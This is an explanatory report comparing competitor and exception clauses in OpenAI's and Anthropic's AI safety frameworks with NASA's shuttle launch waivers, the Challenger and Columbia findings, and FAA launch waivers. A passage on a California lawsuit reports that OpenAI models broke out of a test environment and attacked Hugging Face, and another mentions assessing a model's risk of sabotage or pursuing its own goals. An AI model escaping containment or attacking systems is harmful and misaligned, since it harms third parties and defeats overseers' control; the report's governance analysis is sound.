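# Exception clauses in frontier AI safety frameworks compared with formal launch waivers

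## What are safety frameworks, exception clauses and launch waivers?

A safety framework is an AI developer's policy on which dangerous abilities it will test its models for and what protections it will put in place once a model has them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company dates the first version to September 2023 and lists seven later versions up to May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its framework the Preparedness Framework.

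An exception clause is a provision in a safety framework that lets the developer proceed without safeguards the framework would otherwise require. A launch waiver comes from an older practice at NASA, the US space agency, where an official can release a programme from a requirement while the requirement itself stays in force. In both cases, an organisation goes ahead without meeting its own written condition for doing so. Anyone reviewing the decision later will want to know who made it, on what grounds, and who could have checked it.

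### Who writes a framework and who enforces it

The developer writes its own framework and mostly polices itself. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI commits to working with independent evaluators when it thinks a release warrants deeper testing and suitable evaluators are available. Anthropic relies somewhat less on self-supervision. Since April 2026, its policy has allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, to request an external review of the company's risk reports and to approve the choice of reviewers.

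California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a framework, and the European Union has a code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework*, rather than its Preparedness Framework, as its framework under the California act and its public summary for the European code. When OpenAI (2026) announced the new document in May, it described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. A promise that OpenAI makes only in the Preparedness Framework is therefore probably voluntary.

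AI developers can still be sued under general law. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI after its models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), his office alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* gives the grounds as public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which apply to businesses of every kind. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

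### From threshold to safeguard

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. For biology and chemistry, for example, OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it can give people with only a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, beyond what they could get from unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must then apply security controls of a set standard, and it must add safeguards against misuse before it releases the model outside the company. It might monitor users, restrict access to people it trusts, or train the model to refuse dangerous requests.

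OpenAI takes several steps to decide whether a model needs the safeguard. It first runs automated tests, each with a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the threshold. The tests for biological weapons cover five stages, from the idea through acquiring materials to release. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which then makes a determination, a judgement on whether the model has reached the threshold. The group also weighs how sound the tests were, so the scores alone do not decide the outcome. It can find that the model has or has not reached the threshold, or ask for deeper work such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to draw out dangerous answers.

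If the answer is yes, a second document, the Safeguards Report, lists the ways the model could lead to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The report matches each of them with safeguards, gives evidence of how well the safeguards work, and estimates the remaining risk. The group then recommends release, requests more evidence, or finds the safeguards insufficient, and the leadership makes the final decision. In the 2025 text, OpenAI commits to halting further development of a model that reaches the Critical threshold until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

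Much depends on the requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post that accompanied the text, advertised stronger requirements for what the phrase means in practice. A critic who writes as ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new version clearer than the old one but objected that OpenAI does not state the level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This matters for exceptions because, without a stated standard for safeguards, nobody can say with confidence when a developer has gone ahead without adequate ones.

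### Requirements, waivers and flight reviews at NASA

At NASA, a requirement is something that a programme must do or that its equipment must satisfy, as set out in a directive or specification. At some point the agency puts the requirement under configuration control, after which it can be changed only through a formal procedure. A NASA handbook for software engineers distinguishes two kinds of documented authorisation not to meet a requirement. A deviation is granted before the requirement comes under configuration control, and a waiver is granted afterwards. Neither removes the requirement, which still applies to every project without its own deviation or waiver.

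Under the handbook's process, a project seeking relief from a requirement applies to the Technical Authority for that requirement, an official whom the agency has made responsible for it. The Technical Authority checks how critical the software is, reads the project's justification and risk assessment, and consults the safety organisation at the same NASA centre. Often two authorities must agree, one for engineering and one for safety. The paperwork can be light, because a compliance matrix, a table that sets the project's plans against each requirement, serves as the waiver once the right authorities approve it. This edition of the handbook accompanies a directive that NASA has since replaced. It also postdates the shuttle's worst failures, so it is evidence of how NASA came to think a waiver should work, not of how shuttle managers behaved.

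The shuttle programme had a further term, the launch constraint: an open problem that engineers had to resolve, or justify flying with, before the next flight. Whether a shuttle was ready to fly at all was a matter for the Flight Readiness Review. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which investigated the loss of the shuttle Challenger in January 1986, described it as a series of reviews at four ascending levels:

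- At Level IV the contractors certified in writing that the parts they were responsible for were ready to fly.
- At Level III NASA's project managers at the Johnson and Marshall space centres received those certificates. At the Kennedy centre, the launch site, the director chaired a review of the launch support equipment.
- At Level II each part of the programme confirmed to the programme manager at Johnson that it had finished manufacture, assembly, testing and checkout.
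- At Level I the Associate Administrator for Space Flight, from NASA headquarters, chaired a conference about two weeks before launch, with the agency's chief engineer, the centre directors and senior contractor representatives.

A Mission Management Team took over after the last conference, from 48 hours before launch until the crew had left the vehicle. It met a day before launch to close any remaining work and hear of new problems. Senior officials thus relied on what people below them chose to certify and mention. A manager could sign a readiness certificate, which states that the hardware is fit to fly, without drawing attention to a waiver, which records that a requirement is unmet.

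### Four ways of going ahead

Suppose a developer has promised not to release any model above its biology threshold without tested safeguards against misuse. It wants to release such a model, but the safeguards are not ready. It has four options other than simply breaking the promise.

The developer could grant a waiver, in which someone with the authority to do so releases this one model from the requirement, perhaps for a month and for a small group of customers. The developer's promise would still apply to every other model.

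A developer could rely on an exception clause, a condition it wrote into its framework beforehand. The best-known kind is the competitor clause, which depends on what another developer has released or is about to release. The usual argument for it is that if a rival's unprotected model is already on the market, a second one adds little risk. This argument concerns marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what already exists, rather than total risk.

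A developer could revise the framework. Anthropic did this in May 2025 when it changed its ASL-3 Security Standard, the protections against theft that it requires for models above certain thresholds. Previously, the only insiders the standard did not have to protect against were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, and described the revision as minor. Protections that failed against these people could now meet the standard. In *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, shortly after the company concluded that its model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattack.

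Or the developer could determine that the model has not reached the threshold, in which case the safeguards never fall due. If that is correct, the developer has not departed from the framework. But the judgement becomes more subjective as models approach the threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have obliged the company to make a full case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic conceded in the same notice that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and rested on assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for models of that strength. Doubt can also end in a decision that a model has reached the threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding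 to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had decided that the model met it.

Of the four, only the waiver by its nature produces a record of an exception. The project does not meet a requirement that still applies, so it needs a document to show that it has permission, and under NASA's definition an undocumented authorisation is not a waiver. A developer that uses an exception clause is complying with its framework as written, so it has no requirement to waive, and a record appears only if the drafters made one a condition, as OpenAI did when it tied its competitor clause to a public acknowledgement. Revision can leave a record of how the rules changed. Anthropic publishes most of its new versions with the changes marked, so a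 reader can learn what the rule used to be, but not necessarily whether a particular model would have failed the old one or who proposed the change. A determination may be documented in detail, and OpenAI undertakes to document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning and to give employees a summary on request. However, those documents record a finding about the model, and if the finding is that the model is still some way from the threshold, they contain no exception to review.

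An open breach, made without permission of any kind, is not one of the four. It comes to light, if at all, through an investigation or a noncompliance report, in which an employee tells the company that it may have broken its own framework. In this report, "departure" means any case in which a developer does not follow its own framework, regardless of the paperwork.

### Seven things a record should contain

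This reference uses the seven items below to compare these different papers. The list was compiled for this reference from NASA practice, and NASA does not publish it as a test.

1. The requirement departed from. A NASA request concerns a particular numbered requirement, not a general wish for latitude.
2. Who asked. The request comes from the project or its lead engineer.
3. Who approved. NASA assigns each requirement to a Technical Authority, so the person entitled to say yes is known beforehand.
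4. The reasons and evidence. The justification has to be clear and complete enough for the approver to judge it, and the approver also considers hazard reports and analyses of how the system might fail.
5. The scope and expiry. NASA does not grant waivers permanently, because a later mission may reuse the software in a more critical role.
6. Who else must see the record. The centre's safety organisation takes part, and for software waivers decided at headquarters the agency's safety chief must approve as well.
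7. Whether the record is kept and retrievable. Projects archive their waivers, and NASA, in an older edition of the handbook, mentions a web page that displayed approved ones for general reference.

The first three items make a decision attributable, because they identify which requirement was set aside, who asked for this and who approved it. The other four make it reviewable, because they give its reasons and limits to someone who can challenge it, at the time or years later. The seven items don't show whether the decision was wise. A developer can document all of them and still authorise a reckless launch, or judge the risk correctly without documenting any.

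The first group does not guarantee the second either. The Challenger commission could name the manager who had waived a launch constraint on the shuttle's booster rockets six times in a row, but the officials at Levels I and II had not known about the constraint or the waivers.

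## What record did shuttle waivers leave, and what did NASA change afterwards?

The seals that held burning gas inside the space shuttle's solid-fuel boosters were a weak point, and NASA officials approved flights in writing despite it. In March 1983, NASA headquarters waived a design requirement that one of these seals no longer met. From July 1985, a project manager at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama lifted a launch constraint on a similar seal before one flight after another. Most of what is known about these decisions comes from the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, William Rogers.

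### A seal that lost its back-up

Morton Thiokol, the contractor, built each booster from steel cases stacked one on another. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between cases, called a field joint, and a similar pair sealed the joint between the lowest case and the nozzle. The primary ring had to hold back the gas, and the secondary ring was a backup. A layer of putty shielded both from the heat.

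Doubts about the field joint began with a pressure test in 1977. It showed that the metal parts bent away from each other, which loosened their grip on the rings just after ignition. Thiokol did not think this would cause significant problems. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable, and a Marshall memorandum of January 1978 warned of hot gas leaks and catastrophic failure. The Rogers Commission recounts that NASA kept the design but tightened the fit with larger rings and thicker shims.

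In November 1980 NASA classified the joint as Criticality 1R on its Critical Items List, a register of parts whose failure could destroy the vehicle. The R stood for redundancy and meant that a second ring would hold if the first failed. Yet according to the entry, nobody knew whether the second ring would seal once the motor passed about 40 per cent of its maximum expected pressure. After further tests in May 1982, Marshall's managers concluded that it would not. On 17 December 1982 they reclassified the joint as Criticality 1, a single point of failure that could kill the crew.

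### The waiver of March 1983

The new classification put the joint in conflict with paragraph 2.8 of the shuttle's programme requirements, dated June 1977. That paragraph required flight subsystems to be at least "fail-safe", meaning they could suffer one failure and still bring the mission to a successful end. It exempted the primary structure, the heat shield and pressure vessels, but not a joint that depended on one ring. The programme could redesign the joint, stop flying or obtain a waiver.

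It obtained a waiver. Glynn Lunney, the Level II manager at the time, told the Commission that he had been involved in approving it. Level II forwarded the waiver to headquarters, where L. Michael Weeks, an associate administrator for space flight, approved it on 28 March 1983. The shuttle flew its sixth mission, STS-6, on 4 April. Arnold Aldrich, who later ran the programme, and Richard Kohrs, who took part in the Level II review, said in interviews that NASA approved the waiver so that STS-6 could fly, but Weeks denied any connection.

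This is a good record by the standards listed in the previous section, though the reasoning behind the waiver is harder to defend. The Rogers Commission could identify the requirement, the officials who approved the waiver and the date. The one irregularity was that the waiver did not go through the Program Requirements Control Board, the formal body for such decisions, although representatives of the board signed it.

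Weeks said that he had signed because of a 1980 review of the shuttle's propulsion. But that review came before the May 1982 tests that led Marshall to remove the R. The reviewers had also called the evidence on the joint inadequate and asked for full-scale tests, and the programme had replied that existing and planned testing met the intent of the request. Weeks added that people in the programme regarded the booster as "one of the least worrisome things we had".

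Howard McIntosh, a Thiokol engineer, wrote the case for keeping the joint in December 1982. He set out to justify flying on one working ring, citing leak tests, test firings and the good record of the Titan, an Air Force rocket with a similar joint. However, he also included test data suggesting that the second ring would stay in place. McIntosh later told investigators that he had thought the joint was already 1R.

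Lunney similarly had assumed that both rings would work on most flights, and that the second would fail only if the parts' dimensions happened to combine badly. Marshall's managers agreed. But neither the Critical Items List nor the waiver included this qualification, so the officials who approved the waiver were relying on a more optimistic assumption than the one in the document. Engineers who disagreed, as Ray did, had no statement of that assumption to challenge.

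The waiver also did not reach everyone who might have objected. Milton Silveira, NASA's chief engineer, told the Commission that if he had known in 1982 that the seal had no back-up, he would have insisted on a design change straight away. John Young, the chief of the astronaut office, called it "the secret seal". Documents at Marshall and Thiokol still listed the joint as Criticality 1R long after its classification had changed, even though Thiokol officials had apparently received copies of the paperwork.

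### The launch constraint of July 1985

O-ring damage was rare at first but became common from 1984. In February of that year, a flight returned with two eroded primary rings, and NASA cleared the next flight while accepting that some erosion might recur. Thiokol had calculated that a jet of hot gas could erode a ring by at most 90 thousandths of an inch, and tests showed that a ring could lose 95 thousandths and still seal. NASA used this narrow margin to justify further flights.

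On 25 June 1985 Thiokol opened a nozzle joint from flight 51-B, which had flown in April. The primary ring had never sealed, and it had lost 171 thousandths of an inch as a result, almost twice the supposed maximum. Gas had passed it and eroded the secondary ring by 32 thousandths. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster project manager, told the Rogers Commission that this was a new kind of event that "we certainly did not understand". He and Marshall's problem assessment committee placed a launch constraint on the shuttle. Marshall's records date the constraint to 10 July 1985.

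Marshall already had a rule, stated in a letter of September 1980, that every open problem on the most critical items was a launch constraint until engineers had resolved it or there was enough reason to conclude that it "will not occur" on the next vehicle. Marshall tracked these problems in its problem assessment system, which held dated entries for each one. Before a flight, quality staff would warn Mulloy and his subordinate Lawrence Wear, who managed the rocket motor, that a problem was still open. Wear would present the case for flying, Mulloy would decide whether to accept it, and the project office would initial the entry.

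The file on the nozzle joint lists the constraint against six flights (51-F, 51-I, 51-J, 61-A, 61-B and 61-C) and records that each could go ahead. Beside the entries are the initials JWT, for Jim Thomas of Wear's office, or LOW, for Wear himself. Wear thought most of the entries also had an L, for "lifted". Someone wrote by hand on the last page that the project manager could lift the constraint.

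None of those initials were Mulloy's, but he testified that the decision was his. He agreed with Rogers that he had both imposed the constraint and lifted it. Asked whom he consulted, he named Wear, who reported to him and brought him the reasons for flying. The file shows which office cleared each flight, but the Commission needed testimony to establish who held the authority. It also learned that Mulloy had not needed to persuade anyone outside his own line of command.

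The witnesses used "lifting" and "waiving" interchangeably when they spoke of the constraint. Each clearance resembled a waiver in substance, because it let one flight launch while the constraint stayed in place for the next.

The file also records reasons. The entry for 51-F, part of which Mulloy read out, gave a predicted worst-case loss of 75 thousandths of an inch for the secondary ring, while tests had shown that a ring could survive a loss of 125. It also cited a leak check at 100 pounds per square inch. In his testimony, Mulloy relied more on a check at 200 pounds, which he said guaranteed a sound primary ring. The putty could hide a leak at the lower pressure, and he believed that this had happened on 51-B.

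The commissioners questioned both grounds. Richard Feynman pointed out that the erosion model was fitted to the average of the earlier data, so actual erosion could easily be twice the prediction. Mulloy said he had not known that. The Commission's executive director, Alton Keel, had counted nozzle joint problems at each check pressure. He found one in the eight flights checked at 50 pounds, five in the eight checked at 100, and seven in the eight checked at 200. The higher-pressure check blew holes in the putty, which let gas reach the rings. Mulloy accepted that the check could make holes, but he would not draw a conclusion from pressure alone, because the putty and how technicians applied it had also changed.

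Five of the six cleared flights came back with erosion, soot or signs of heat at one or more of the booster's joints, according to the Commission's table of O-ring damage. Robert Hotz, another commissioner, suggested that whenever the damage exceeded expectations, the amount considered safe had risen too. Mulloy agreed, but added that the stronger leak check had been part of the reasoning.

Marshall had held up at least one launch over a serious problem. Wear said he had never refused to waive a constraint because the problem was too serious, but Mulloy described how an earlier mission, STS-9, waited on the ground for about two months after the nozzle on the previous flight eroded badly. NASA rolled the shuttle back from the pad and replaced part of the booster before launch, so the waiver followed a change to the hardware. In 1985 no one redesigned the nozzle joint, but Mulloy cited the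 leak check, further analysis and a continuing search for something better than the putty.

### A closure that nobody approved

The file for Challenger's last flight, 51-L, wrongly shows the problem as resolved, although Mulloy and Wear both testified that they considered the constraint still in force.

The mistake grew out of an effort to close old issues. According to Commission staff, Thomas had told Thiokol in a telephone conference to close all issues more than six months old, and a Thiokol manager, Brian Russell, confirmed this. On 10 December 1985 Allan McDonald of Thiokol wrote to Wear proposing that Marshall drop the O-ring problem from the tracking system. Wear understood him to be arguing that the readiness reviews already covered the problem, so Thiokol was reporting it twice. Two weeks later Wear complained to the company that 20 problems were open and that it had closed only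 one in six months. He told the Commission that he had wanted Thiokol to solve the problems, not remove them from the list.

Mulloy and Wear decided to reject McDonald's proposal because they valued the tracking system as a second check. But Wear never answered the letter, and the staff who kept the system took the proposal as grounds for closing the file. The record dates the constraint's closure to 18 December, and the last entry, dated 23 January 1986, lists the whole problem as closed. Wear's name appears on the approval line. When Keel asked whether he had approved the closure, Wear said no and pointed out that the entry lacked the initials on the others.

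A reader who knew to look for initials could have spotted the error. Joseph Sutter, a commissioner who had led the design of the Boeing 747, asked whether users of the file checked for the signatures, and Mulloy conceded that they did not. The false entry also defeated the system's purpose as a warning, because quality staff saw the problem listed as closed and did not raise it at the reviews for 51-L.

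Mulloy maintained that he had, in effect, waived the constraint for 51-L as well, based on what his team presented at the Flight Readiness Review. But the Commission found no mention of the O-ring problem in the several inches of paper that the 51-L readiness reviews produced. Mulloy's word is the only evidence of a waiver for 51-L, whereas the waivers for the six earlier flights are on file with reasons and initials.

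A correct file might not have saved the crew. On the evening of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching with the O-rings colder than 53 degrees Fahrenheit, and the company's managers then reversed the recommendation. Mulloy testified that he would have reacted the same way had he known about the mistaken entry. When Keel suggested that that night's whole argument had taken place under a launch constraint, Mulloy replied that he had not thought of it in those terms. The Thiokol side could not have used the constraint as an argument either. Five of its people, including McDonald and the engineer Roger Boisjoly, told the Commission that they had not known NASA was waiving a launch constraint, although Thiokol's own letters had cited the number of the file that contained it.

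### Why the upper levels did not know

NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to Level II, but Marshall did not. As a result, Jesse Moore, who headed space flight at Level I, and Aldrich, by then the programme manager at Level II, did not know about the constraint when they reviewed Challenger's readiness.

Officials at the higher reviews had heard something about O-rings. Sally Ride, an astronaut who sat on the Commission, asked Mulloy whether he had ever told those reviews that he had waived a launch constraint on the nozzle joint. He answered that his team had addressed the recurring concern, but not in those words. He explained that the Level I review usually lasted no more than four hours, so each level shortened what it passed upwards. In February 1985 Thiokol had given Marshall six or eight charts on O-ring damage, including a warning that cold made gas more likely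 to blow past a ring. Level I received a single entry listing the risk as acceptable because of limited exposure and redundancy, although NASA had ruled out the redundancy in its own classification two years earlier.

Aldrich told the Commission about another reporting channel that had failed. Each project had to log anomalies from a flight and submit them to his office, Level II, for formal closure. The booster project did not class O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it submitted no reports of it. Headquarters and Marshall had also discussed the joint in the summer of 1985 without involving him. Weeks, who had signed the 1983 waiver, was among those at headquarters who learned of the damage on 51-B. He received a memorandum about it three days after the inspection. In August he attended a briefing where Thiokol called the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint the most critical problem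 but advised that it was safe to continue flying.

People at NASA headquarters had seen evidence that the seals were failing, but they had not seen that Marshall considered the problem serious enough to hold up launches by default, or that one manager was waiving that hold for each flight.

Marshall had kept the file, but the investigators learned of it only after their public hearings, when one of them, interviewing staff at Thiokol, came across a monthly problem report that cited a Marshall tracking number. The Commission asked Marshall about the number, and Marshall found the file in its records. In May 1986, Rogers told witnesses that the Commission had asked NASA for everything relevant and still had to discover this for itself.

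The Commission concluded that waiving launch constraints appeared to have come "at the expense of flight safety". NASA had no system that required all levels of management to consider constraints and waivers. The Commission was also troubled by a tendency among Marshall's managers to try to solve serious problems internally rather than report them. It recommended a policy on how NASA imposes and removes launch constraints, recordings of the readiness reviews, and a safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's administrator.

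### Did the managers break the rules?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known alternative account in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that managers had followed the safety rules, not knowingly broken them to keep to a schedule. A waiver was a regular NASA procedure with its own forms, analysis and signatures, and lifting a constraint between flights was equally ordinary. Outsiders thought "waive" meant brushing a rule aside. In her view, the failure was that engineers and managers had gradually come to treat damage to the O-rings as normal, a process she named the normalisation of deviance.

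The 1983 waiver fits this account well. The programme recognised that the joint no longer met a requirement, wrote down a case for keeping the joint, and obtained signatures at the proper levels. It bypassed the control board without excluding the board's representatives. Much of the record on the launch constraint also fits. Marshall's procedure gave the project office a part in clearing each flight, and nobody at the hearings disputed that Mulloy had the authority he claimed.

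The documents show managers departing from the rules in two places, though. Marshall should have reported the constraint to Level II but did not. The 1980 letter also allowed a constraint to lapse only when there was reason to think the problem would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy could argue that he met this test for the nozzle joint, since he believed the stronger leak check would prevent a repeat of 51-B. But he also told the Commission that under the system flights went ahead with an "acknowledged chance" of recurrence.

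The field joint, the kind that destroyed Challenger, is a plainer case. It was a Criticality 1 item with an open problem file from February 1984, so under the letter's wording it should also have had a constraint, but it was recorded in the file as having none. According to the Commission, a March 1984 entry described erosion as something that might happen on future flights but was "not a constraint to future launches", because a ring could survive it. This was a reason to tolerate the problem, whereas the letter required a reason to believe it would not occur. Ride asked Mulloy why he had put a constraint on the nozzle joint but not on the field joint. He said that he had not really thought about it, then offered the explanation that only the primary ring had eroded in the field joints, and that it had still sealed.

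These breaches are consistent with Vaughan's explanation of how the managers thought, since people who regard damage as normal may well stop noticing that a rule was written for a stricter standard. But it is too generous to say that the managers followed the rules in 1985, because they followed the procedure for clearing a flight while neglecting the test that was supposed to govern it.

### The Columbia board and the independent authority

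NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, on 1 February 2003, after a piece of insulating foam struck the wing during launch. In its *Report* (2003), the Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted 4,222 items across the whole vehicle in the two highest criticality categories, of which 3,233 had waivers. More than 36 per cent of those waivers (well over a thousand) had gone ten years without review.

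A shuttle could not carry a backup for every part, and NASA needed a waiver for any critical part it could not redesign or replace, so the number of waivers is not damning in itself. Their age is more serious, because a justification written in 1990 rested on what engineers knew then, and the parts had since aged and flown. The 1983 waiver had already shown that a decision could rest on evidence superseded by newer tests, yet the board found that NASA did not reliably review old waivers. The board compared NASA unfavourably with the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which seldom granted waivers.

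The board recommended taking the power to grant waivers away from the people with a launch date to meet. An independent technical authority would own the shuttle's technical requirements and be the only body able to waive them. Headquarters would fund this authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. It would also verify that a shuttle was ready for launch and decide what counted as an anomaly. This last power addressed a failure common to both accidents. Marshall had not classed O-ring erosion as an anomaly in 1985. In 2002, after foam from the fuel tank hit a booster, managers declined to class the strike as an anomaly and let two more missions, including Columbia's last, fly before the analysis was due.

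NASA adopted the principle but changed the form. It first gave the authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to named specialists, and later spread it among the Technical Authorities described in the previous section. NASA's 2021 procedural requirements for space flight programmes provide for three kinds of Technical Authority, covering engineering, safety, and health and medicine. They report through their own chain of command and are funded independently of the programmes. The organisation responsible for a requirement may also delegate the power to grant relief from it.

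The programme or project manager must formally accept the risk as a separate step, and the relevant Technical Authority must concur. Where human safety is at stake, the people who will bear the risk, or someone who speaks for them, must also consent. Under these rules Mulloy could still have argued for flying and accepted the risk for his project, but he could not have cleared the flight on a subordinate's advice alone, and the astronauts would have had to be told about the seal.

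A NASA project's compliance matrix is part of its project plan, so a later reader can find an approved exception next to the rule it modifies. This and the practice of archiving waivers address the problem the Commission's investigators had in 1986, when they found the file only by accident. The Columbia board complained that old waivers were not being reread, and neither practice guarantees that they will be.

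### Waivers from an outside regulator

NASA still decides on its own waivers, however independent its Technical Authority may be. Commercial launch companies in the United States instead need a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which is responsible for protecting the public and its property from the rocket. By law, the FAA may waive a requirement for an individual applicant if it finds that the waiver is in the public interest and will not endanger public health and safety, property, national security or foreign policy. The company must petition for the waiver, identify the rule and give its reasons. The FAA has published some of its waiver decisions in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, with the risk limit concerned and the agency's reasoning.

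The company therefore cannot approve its own request, and the FAA can refuse it. SpaceX sought a waiver to exceed the maximum public risk that federal rules allow when it launched SN8, a prototype of its Starship rocket, from Boca Chica, Texas. If the rocket exploded in certain weather, the pressure wave might travel far enough to break windows and injure people. The FAA refused, and SpaceX launched anyway on 9 December 2020. The rocket exploded on landing, with no reported injuries.

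SpaceX launched despite the FAA's refusal. The refusal made it clear afterwards which requirement applied and that SpaceX had no permission to depart from it, and the agency treated the launch as a violation. It ordered the company to investigate and suspended any testing at Boca Chica that could affect public safety until it had approved corrective actions. It then wrote those actions into the licence for the next prototype, SN9, which flew on 2 February 2021.

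## What do frameworks allow when a competitor releases first?

An AI developer that writes a competitor clause into its safety framework also decides for itself whether a rival's behaviour has triggered the clause, whereas SpaceX had to ask a regulator before it exceeded a risk limit. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains a competitor clause. Anthropic had one in earlier versions of its policy, and in February 2026 it went further and made its commitment to pause depend on its position relative to competitors.

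### OpenAI's conditions

In section 4.3 of the 2025 framework, headed "Marginal risk", OpenAI considers what it would do if another developer developed or released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. Such a model could raise the risk of severe harm in the world and limit how far OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area of capability, but only if:

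- it assesses that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges that it is making the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to validate this claim.

In the blog post announcing the framework, OpenAI refers only to a competitor that releases a high-risk system, whereas the framework also covers one that develops such a system without releasing it. OpenAI also promises in the post to confirm that "the risk landscape has actually changed", which is harder than confirming what one competitor did. The post leaves out the framework's promise to share information.

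It is unclear how OpenAI would confirm the state of a rival's safeguards. If the rival has published its model's weights (the files that make up the trained model), anyone can download them and test what the model can do and how easily its refusals can be removed. If the rival offers the model only through its own service, outsiders can still test the refusals, but they can't see how the rival monitors its users or protects the weights from theft, and they can see even less of an unreleased model.

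In 2026, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which put it at some competitive disadvantage. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company described the pause as the kind of choice it has to make without knowing whether other labs apply comparable standards. This admission does not show that the clause is unusable, because training is less visible from outside than a released product. But the safeguards in OpenAI's framework include security controls and, for Critical models, protections during development. To compare those with a rival's, OpenAI would need the sort of information it says it lacks.

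Capabilities are hard to compare too. OpenAI has proposed that the industry set limits using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that one lab's perplexity values are hard to compare with another's, InfoCom reports.

The condition about overall risk is probably a test of marginal risk rather than a limit on total risk. OpenAI has to assess whether its own adjustment would meaningfully increase the overall risk, and by then the baseline already includes the competitor's model. OpenAI gives no figure for a meaningful increase, and the clause does not require it to publish the assessment.

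The public acknowledgement could also be brief, because the clause does not require OpenAI to name the competitor, publish its evidence or say how far it has lowered its safeguards. Some of this might become public anyway, because OpenAI commits to publishing its reasoning for major deployments and, for models beyond the High threshold, information about their safeguards. OpenAI can summarise or redact those disclosures to protect intellectual property or safety.

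OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the competitor is the only one that sets a minimum level of protection, and OpenAI includes it to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". That minimum depends on the competitor, so if the competitor's model has no safeguards, almost any safeguard would be enough. OpenAI does not specify who would receive the information that validates its claim to be more protective, so it could meet this condition without giving the public enough information to check the claim.

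Section 4.3 does not name the person or body that makes these judgements, so presumably OpenAI's leadership would make them in the usual way, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice. The adjustment would apply to a whole area of capability, such as biology, whereas each of Marshall's waivers of the O-ring constraint cleared a single flight. It would also have no expiry date. If the competitor improved its safeguards, OpenAI might have to improve its own to keep its promise to stay more protective. But if the competitor withdrew the model, the clause would not clearly require OpenAI to restore its original standard.

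### Competitors can matter without the clause

A competitor's release can also affect OpenAI's safeguards through the company's ordinary approval process. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments". This involves reviewing other developers' models that have crossed the thresholds and any public evidence of how those developers protect them.

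OpenAI does not explain whether this evidence should lead to stronger or weaker safeguards. The group might conclude that a world with more biological risk calls for more caution, or that weaker safeguards are enough because dangerous help is already available elsewhere. In the second case, OpenAI would record that its safeguards were sufficient, not that it had lowered its requirements, so it would not have to acknowledge an adjustment or stay more protective than other developers.

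A competitor's release is less likely to change whether an OpenAI model reaches the biology threshold, because the threshold's 2021 baseline stays fixed. The release can only change OpenAI's view of how much protection a model needs after crossing the threshold.

### Is OpenAI's clause still in force?

OpenAI does not appear to have replaced the 2025 framework by the end of November 2026, so the clause probably still stands. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI wrote that it would "evolve" the framework to bring together its safeguards for training and deployment, but it did not mention the competitor clause. Six weeks later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI was still working on a framework for the safety documentation it now thought developers should prepare before large training runs.

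OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that it would update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but it apparently designated Astra as Critical before finishing the update. The competitor clause covers both High and Critical models, so as written it applies to Astra.

OpenAI would face a separate obstacle if it tried to use the clause, because its Frontier Governance Framework, the document it designates for legal purposes, contains no competitor clause. That framework commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds measures that sufficiently reduce the risk. It also covers incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, far below the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm.

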